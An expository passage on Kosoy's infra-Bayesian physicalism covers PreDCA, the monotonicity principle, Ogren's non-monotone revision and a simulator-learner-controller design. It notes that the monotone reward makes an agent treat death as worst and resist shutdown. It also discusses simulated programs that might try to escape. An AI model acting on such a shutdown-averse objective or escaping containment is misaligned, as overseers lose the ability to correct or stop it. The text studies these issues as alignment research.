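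The first step is the easiest to doubt, because a programmer's parents and the staff of a chip factory are also precursors, so PreDCA relies heavily on classifying them correctly. In a later review of the 2021 work, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment, but described it as an informal demonstration. No one has proved that it would find the right person or the right goals.

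### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp example, the transform puts an upper limit on the probability that the program isn't running, but not on the probability that it is. Cases where the program is running disappear when we change the output, so moving weight to them can't make a belief fail. The upper probability that any given program is running is therefore always 1. Kosoy justifies this on the grounds that every description of the world may be incomplete, and finer physical detail might contain further programs.

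Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the agent's reward is 0 if the universe runs the program and 1 if it doesn't. The lowest expected reward is 0 whatever the agent does, even if it destroys every computer it can find. The agent therefore can't act on a preference that a program should not run. According to the monotonicity principle, an agent's reward can't fall when more programs run. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing neither must be the worst outcome and seeing both must be the best.

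For an agent that cares only about its own history, Kosoy and Appel use the reward

$$\max_{h}\ \min_{d\ \text{extending}\ h} R(d),$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories the agent experiences and $d$ over complete histories. The best-off copy determines the reward. If a copy's life ends early, it counts as if the worst possible continuation had followed, so death is the worst outcome and extra copies can only help. They acknowledge that this weighs against getting such an agent to shut down.

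Most people can imagine a world so bad that an empty one would be better. Kosoy regards the conflict with this intuition as the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may simply not be physicalist agents. That would be a problem for PreDCA, because the AI would be fitting a monotone goal to someone who doesn't have a monotone goal. Kosoy has since sketched a variant in which the AI treats the user, but not itself, as having a special place in the world. The user's goals then needn't be monotone, but the theory needs bridge rules again.

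They also argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI that pursued a monotone version of its user's goals would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible, although it would usually have no reason to. One exception they give is an AI that has to satisfy several users and builds a world for each, because Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. They make these arguments informally and warn that they may have overlooked other failures.

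### A version without monotonicity

In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory that drops the principle. He credits the mathematics to Kosoy. Among the beliefs the original transform allows, the new transform starts from those in which the fewest programs run, then adds only what consistency requires. If the lamp ignores the program, the original transform leaves open whether the program is running, while the new one rules this out. The agent can then prefer that a painful simulation not run, and a selfish agent can care about all its copies, not just the best-off one.

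Ogren proves that the new transform always gives a consistent hypothesis and that every consistent hypothesis can come from it. Roughly, a hypothesis is consistent if it specifies a program's output only when the universe is running that program.

A bound proved for a credal set normally still holds when the set shrinks, but under the new transform a bound on which programs run may not. Suppose two agents believe that the lamp is always on. The first knows nothing about the program's output and concludes that the program certainly isn't running. The second also believes that the output is 1, and it concludes that the program is running. The second agent's set lies inside the first's, yet it leads to a conclusion that the first agent had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, called it "cheap", and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

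Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't use evidence to become confident that the program isn't running. The new version lets a designer state a preference against some computation, but a guarantee that the computation isn't happening would therefore depend on the designer's assumptions.

The revision also requires redoing work on quantum mechanics, which Kosoy uses to test the theory. In her account, every measurable quantity has a definite value, distributed according to the standard quantum probabilities, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated. Several proofs in this work rely on monotonicity, and it is an open question whether they have counterparts in the new version.

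### Learning by running programs

A physicalist agent still faces traps, so it can't safely test every hypothesis about the physical world. In Kosoy's sketch of a learning theory, the agent therefore learns about mathematics, where it can repeat an experiment any number of times. It plans using a fixed prior about how the physical world depends on computations, and it can plan better as it learns what programs output.

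Her design has three parts. The simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever programs it receives, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The learner chooses the programs, studies the results, and after $\tau$ steps of training writes a program for the controller. The controller then runs that program and interacts with the outside world. The learner has to choose some experiments at random, because otherwise the worst case would include programs that behave differently in exactly the experiments it chose.

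Kosoy proposes a condition that such an agent should meet. In terms of reward, and leaving out an allowance for randomisation, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_{\tau<N}\big(V^*_\tau-V_\tau\big)\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon(N)}{N}\sum_{\tau<N}\overline P_\tau(\text{the agent exists}),$$

where $V_\tau$ is the value of what the agent does after $\tau$ training steps. The benchmark $V^*_\tau$ is the value of the best policy for that amount of training, with the agent's behaviour after shorter training held fixed. The regret bound $\epsilon(N)$ has to shrink to 0 as $N$ grows. The factor on the right makes the condition stricter when the agent is unlikely to exist, so a designer can't meet it merely by building an agent that hardly ever runs.

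This defines success, but Kosoy gives no algorithm that provably achieves it. In 2025 Ogren still described the lack of a connection to learning theory as the framework's biggest gap.

The condition also ignores the side effects of the simulations, because an agent that took them into account couldn't experiment freely. A simulation might contain a suffering person or a program that tries to escape. Kosoy argues that escape is unlikely, since nothing inside the simulator receives observations from outside during training. This is only partly reassuring, because the agent's prior describes the physical world, and a program the learner runs to test a plan could contain much of that description.
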